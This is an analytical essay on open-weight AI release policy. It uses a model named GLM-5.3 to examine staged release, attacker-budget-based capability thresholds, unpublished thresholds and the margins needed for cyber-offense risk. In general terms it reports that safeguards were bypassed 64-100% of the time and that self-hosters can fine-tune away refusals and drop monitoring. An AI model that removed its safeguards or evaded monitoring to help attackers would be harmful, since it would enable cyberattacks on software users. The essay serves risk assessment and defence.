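Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Selected partners got access first, and Z.ai said it would offer the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying a release of weights. Wagner isn't neutral, since Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, and the framework uses this release to illustrate staged access.

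The GLM-5.3 weights appeared on 28 August. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. This condition won't stop attackers, but the hardware needed to run such a large model may stop some of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the minimum as 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware barrier brutal.

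The two weeks gave defenders some time to find and fix flaws in their software before everyone had the model, which may have made society slightly more resilient, in the framework's terms. The delay did little to reduce what an attacker could extract. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run their own copy can fine-tune away the refusals and leave out the screening and monitoring.

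Attackers may not even need to fine-tune. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison should be treated with some caution. But the result for GLM-5.3 is unsurprising, given how easily researchers have removed refusals from other open models.

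The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. An attacker who fine-tuned GLM-5.3 for this kind of work might do better, so the result is a lower bound on what someone could extract from the weights.

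Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), lists scores on coding, cybersecurity and general tasks. It doesn't report a worst-case test in which evaluators fine-tuned the model for attacks, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss a year earlier. Z.ai may have run one during the two weeks without publishing it. The framework, which came out after the release, describes such tests as necessary before publishing weights. It also recommends testing other kinds of tampering, such as merging the model with another one or editing its internal activity. The public evidence for GLM-5.3 falls well short of that standard.

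Concordia AI and Z.ai also recommend scaling scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them should get the most intensive evaluation, including an outside audit. One that matches them should get standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks. GLM-5.3 would be hard to place. According to Z.ai's figures, it slightly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws (84.5% against 83.8% on CyberGym) but was far behind at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench).

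The comparison with Mythos 5 is also a poor guide to marginal risk. Anthropic offers that model only to vetted organisations, so most attackers can't use it. They could use Kimi K3, an open model that scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests. GLM-5.3 could therefore add a lot to what attackers can do, even though it is well behind the best closed models.

### When the attacker can do what the developer did

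The rule's main weakness is that an actor with a developer's money, computing power, expertise and data can teach almost any capable model almost anything. For such an actor, every model has roughly the same extractable capability, so a threshold can't be used to separate dangerous releases from harmless ones.

GLM-5.3 is an example of this problem. Z.ai built it from the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and the model card attributes every gain to later training. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Two months later, further training had raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. The model also solved 105 of the 869 attack-development tasks in ExploitGym within two hours, up from 29.

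Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, so an actor with similar resources could have done the same with GLM-5.2's public weights. Read literally, the rule would have required evaluators in June to credit GLM-5.2 with a score of at least 54.4%. If that level of ability justified holding back GLM-5.3 in August, it also justified holding back GLM-5.2. By the same reasoning, evaluators should credit GLM-5.3 with the ability of whatever model Z.ai or a similar company could build from it next.

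It is unclear how much of this gain the training revealed and how much it conferred. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai used reinforcement learning in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. The company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended. Some of that skill may have been latent. GLM-5.2 solved 29 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and 39 in six, so extra time alone would not have closed the gap, but a better prompt or many more attempts might have brought out more.

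Knowing whether the skill was latent in GLM-5.2 wouldn't make the rule work. Either way, an actor like Z.ai could get the skill, while an actor with one machine and a few public datasets probably couldn't.

Three invented models show how much a model's risk depends on who is using it. The table gives the best score evaluators could get from each model on a dangerous task. A score of 70 or more counts as too dangerous to release.

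| Resources | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond running the model | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| $1,000 and public data | 30 | 60 | 72 |
| $100,000 and data that specialists have prepared | 45 | 74 | 78 |
| A developer's resources | 85 | 86 | 87 |

The threshold separates the three models only at intermediate attacker budgets. All three pass if the attacker does no fine-tuning. Model Z fails at a budget of $1,000, model Y also fails at $100,000, and all three fail if the attacker has a developer's resources.

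We can write the rule with the budget included. Let S(m) be the model's score after a modification m, and let b be a budget of data, computing, skill and time. The extractable capability is then

E(b) = the highest S(m) among all modifications m that b can pay for

and the developer may release the model if E(b) is below the threshold T. The framework gives a version of T in its red lines but no figure for b at any of its four levels.

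Concordia AI and Z.ai could reply that a powerful actor matters because it can publish what it makes for everyone else to use. Because of this danger, evaluators shouldn't consider only the poorest attackers. But an actor that could build an equally capable model from scratch gains little from the release beyond saving time and money. A reasonable upper limit for b is therefore the budget of the richest actor who still needs somebody else's weights. OpenAI chose roughly this limit for gpt-oss when it assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars but couldn't train such a model alone.

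### How a budget brings the distinction back

A budget that covers only money would leave out most of what separates these actors. In the framework, the skilled developer has public tools, the professional team has engineers, and only the well-resourced actors are said to have data, which is private. This roughly corresponds to the difference between revealing and conferring a capability, because actors with tools but little data can mostly just bring out what a model has already learned, while those with private data can teach it something new.

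The data budget largely determines which conferred abilities count. If evaluators may fine-tune only on harmless text, an ability that appears afterward was very probably latent, because the text didn't supply it. If they may use a laboratory's unpublished records, the test also covers abilities that only someone with those records could add. Under a rule with a stated budget, evaluators never have to determine whether an ability was latent, but a small data budget will produce many of the same results as a rule that requires them to.

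The two rules can still give different results, and when they do, the budget rule is the better guide to misuse. The filtered protein models lacked an ability that public data restored for less than $80. A rule about latent abilities would not have covered this, but a rule that assumed a budget of $1,000 and public data would have. Conversely, a password-locked model may have an ability in its weights that nobody can unlock within the budget, so attackers can't use it for now.

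Developers rarely state such budgets clearly. Zhang finds that assessments of misuse risk routinely leave assumptions about the attacker implicit, state them inconsistently or give no evidence for them. The risk from private models also depends on who the attacker is. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The same model might be no help to a rich state that already has weapons laboratories, and might not help a lone amateur enough to succeed.

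The budget should probably also depend on the harm. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 attackers, a test with a $10,000 budget would cover the 900 who could spend no more than that and miss the other 100. This might be acceptable for an ability that helps people commit fraud, since the 100 richest attackers would add only a limited amount of fraud. For an ability that could help start a pandemic, those 100 could matter more than the other 900. Evaluators should then use a larger budget, even though more models would fail the test.

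A developer that chooses the attacker's budget for its own tests has an incentive to assume a weak attacker. Requiring the developer to publish the budget before testing and report results at several budget levels would make this harder, because readers could see how close the model came to the threshold for an attacker with a slightly larger budget.

### OpenAI's stated attacker and unstated threshold

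OpenAI described its attacker's budget more fully than the framework does, covering money, skill and access to data, partly because METR had asked it to clarify these assumptions. But it was less clear than the framework about the threshold, and has never published the score or combination of scores at which a model counts as High.

METR raised this again after the gpt-oss paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds with METR, explain the reasoning behind them, or say how it had registered them. They may be only one input to the holistic judgment OpenAI describes, but an outsider can't tell how much they affect it.

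If a developer publishes its fine-tuning budget but not its threshold, outsiders can assess the budget but can't tell whether the release followed the developer's own rule. Suppose a developer releases a model that scores 62 after fine-tuning with a seven-figure budget. The release broke the rule if the threshold was 60 but followed it if the threshold was 70. A developer that keeps the threshold secret could also change it after seeing the score without outsiders knowing.

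METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them fixed from one model to the next, but acknowledges that this can be difficult when a developer adds new tests. As a compromise, developers could update the thresholds regularly, provided they share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. This seems workable. Publishing the required score on a multiple-choice test seems unlikely to help an attacker, though secrecy might be justified for a few details that would.

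A score used as a release threshold has to correspond to something dangerous. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the steps towards a working attack. Yet DeepLearning.AI's article on GLM-5.3 reports that in joint US and UK tests, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, in 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 such successes. A threshold of 30% would therefore have stopped a model that never ran arbitrary code in those tests. A limit on the number of completed attacks would be easier to justify than a limit on the overall score.

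### How much margin to leave

If evaluators fine-tune a model to a score of 60 on a certain budget, another team with the same budget might reach 70 by using a better method. Strictly speaking, each successful attempt therefore gives a lower bound on what people could extract, although the framework describes simulated tampering as giving a tighter upper bound. A developer should leave a margin between the best score its evaluators reached and the threshold.

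The developer can choose this margin better by knowing whether the remaining danger is a latent ability or one that somebody would have to teach the model. Better methods can bring out a latent ability after release, but nobody can teach the model an ability that depends on scarce data until they obtain the data.

Suppose the threshold is 70, a model scores 60, and its weights will stay in use for four years. If better elicitation brings out another 3 points of latent ability each year, the score will reach 72, above the threshold. The developer can't prevent this after release, so the model needs to score more than 12 points below the threshold at release.

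Now suppose the model has no more latent ability, but a certain private dataset would add 15 points. The score stays at 60 unless the dataset leaks, which would raise it to 75. If there is a 20% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If the laboratory that holds the data guards it well enough to cut the yearly chance to 2%, the four-year chance falls to about 8%. The developer might then accept a smaller margin if it has good reason to believe that the gain requires the data and that the data is secure.

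Both models score 60 within the budget, but they could become dangerous in different ways, and different people could prevent each outcome. A rule based only on the capability that can be extracted today would miss this difference, so it is useful to distinguish between revealing a capability and conferring one.

Guarding data is likely to work better in biology than in cybersecurity. Some biological knowledge comes only from laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive to repeat. AI agents can produce other kinds of training material. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and scored the model's attempts. People who can produce training material this way don't need to steal a dataset.

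Filtering the training data may also be less useful in cybersecurity, because a developer that wants its model to repair software can't easily keep it from learning how software breaks. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones, and they give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example.

The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that a safe margin in this field could be very large. In June, an evaluator would have needed a margin of 30 points on ExploitBench to allow for that jump. With a threshold of 50%, that margin would have ruled out any open model that scored above 20%, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Some people would welcome that, but it would keep these models from the defenders who use them. A developer could justify a smaller margin by showing that the training behind the jump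 costs more than the attackers it worries about can pay. Z.ai hasn't published what that training cost.

Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend testing again whenever a developer changes its training data, training methods or tools, or the way it releases the model. This would cover each new version before it comes out. It would also make sense to retest older weights when a much better training method appears, since attackers can apply it to those weights too. If an older model then fell in the red zone, the developer couldn't withdraw it but could warn software companies and other defenders about what attackers can now do with it.
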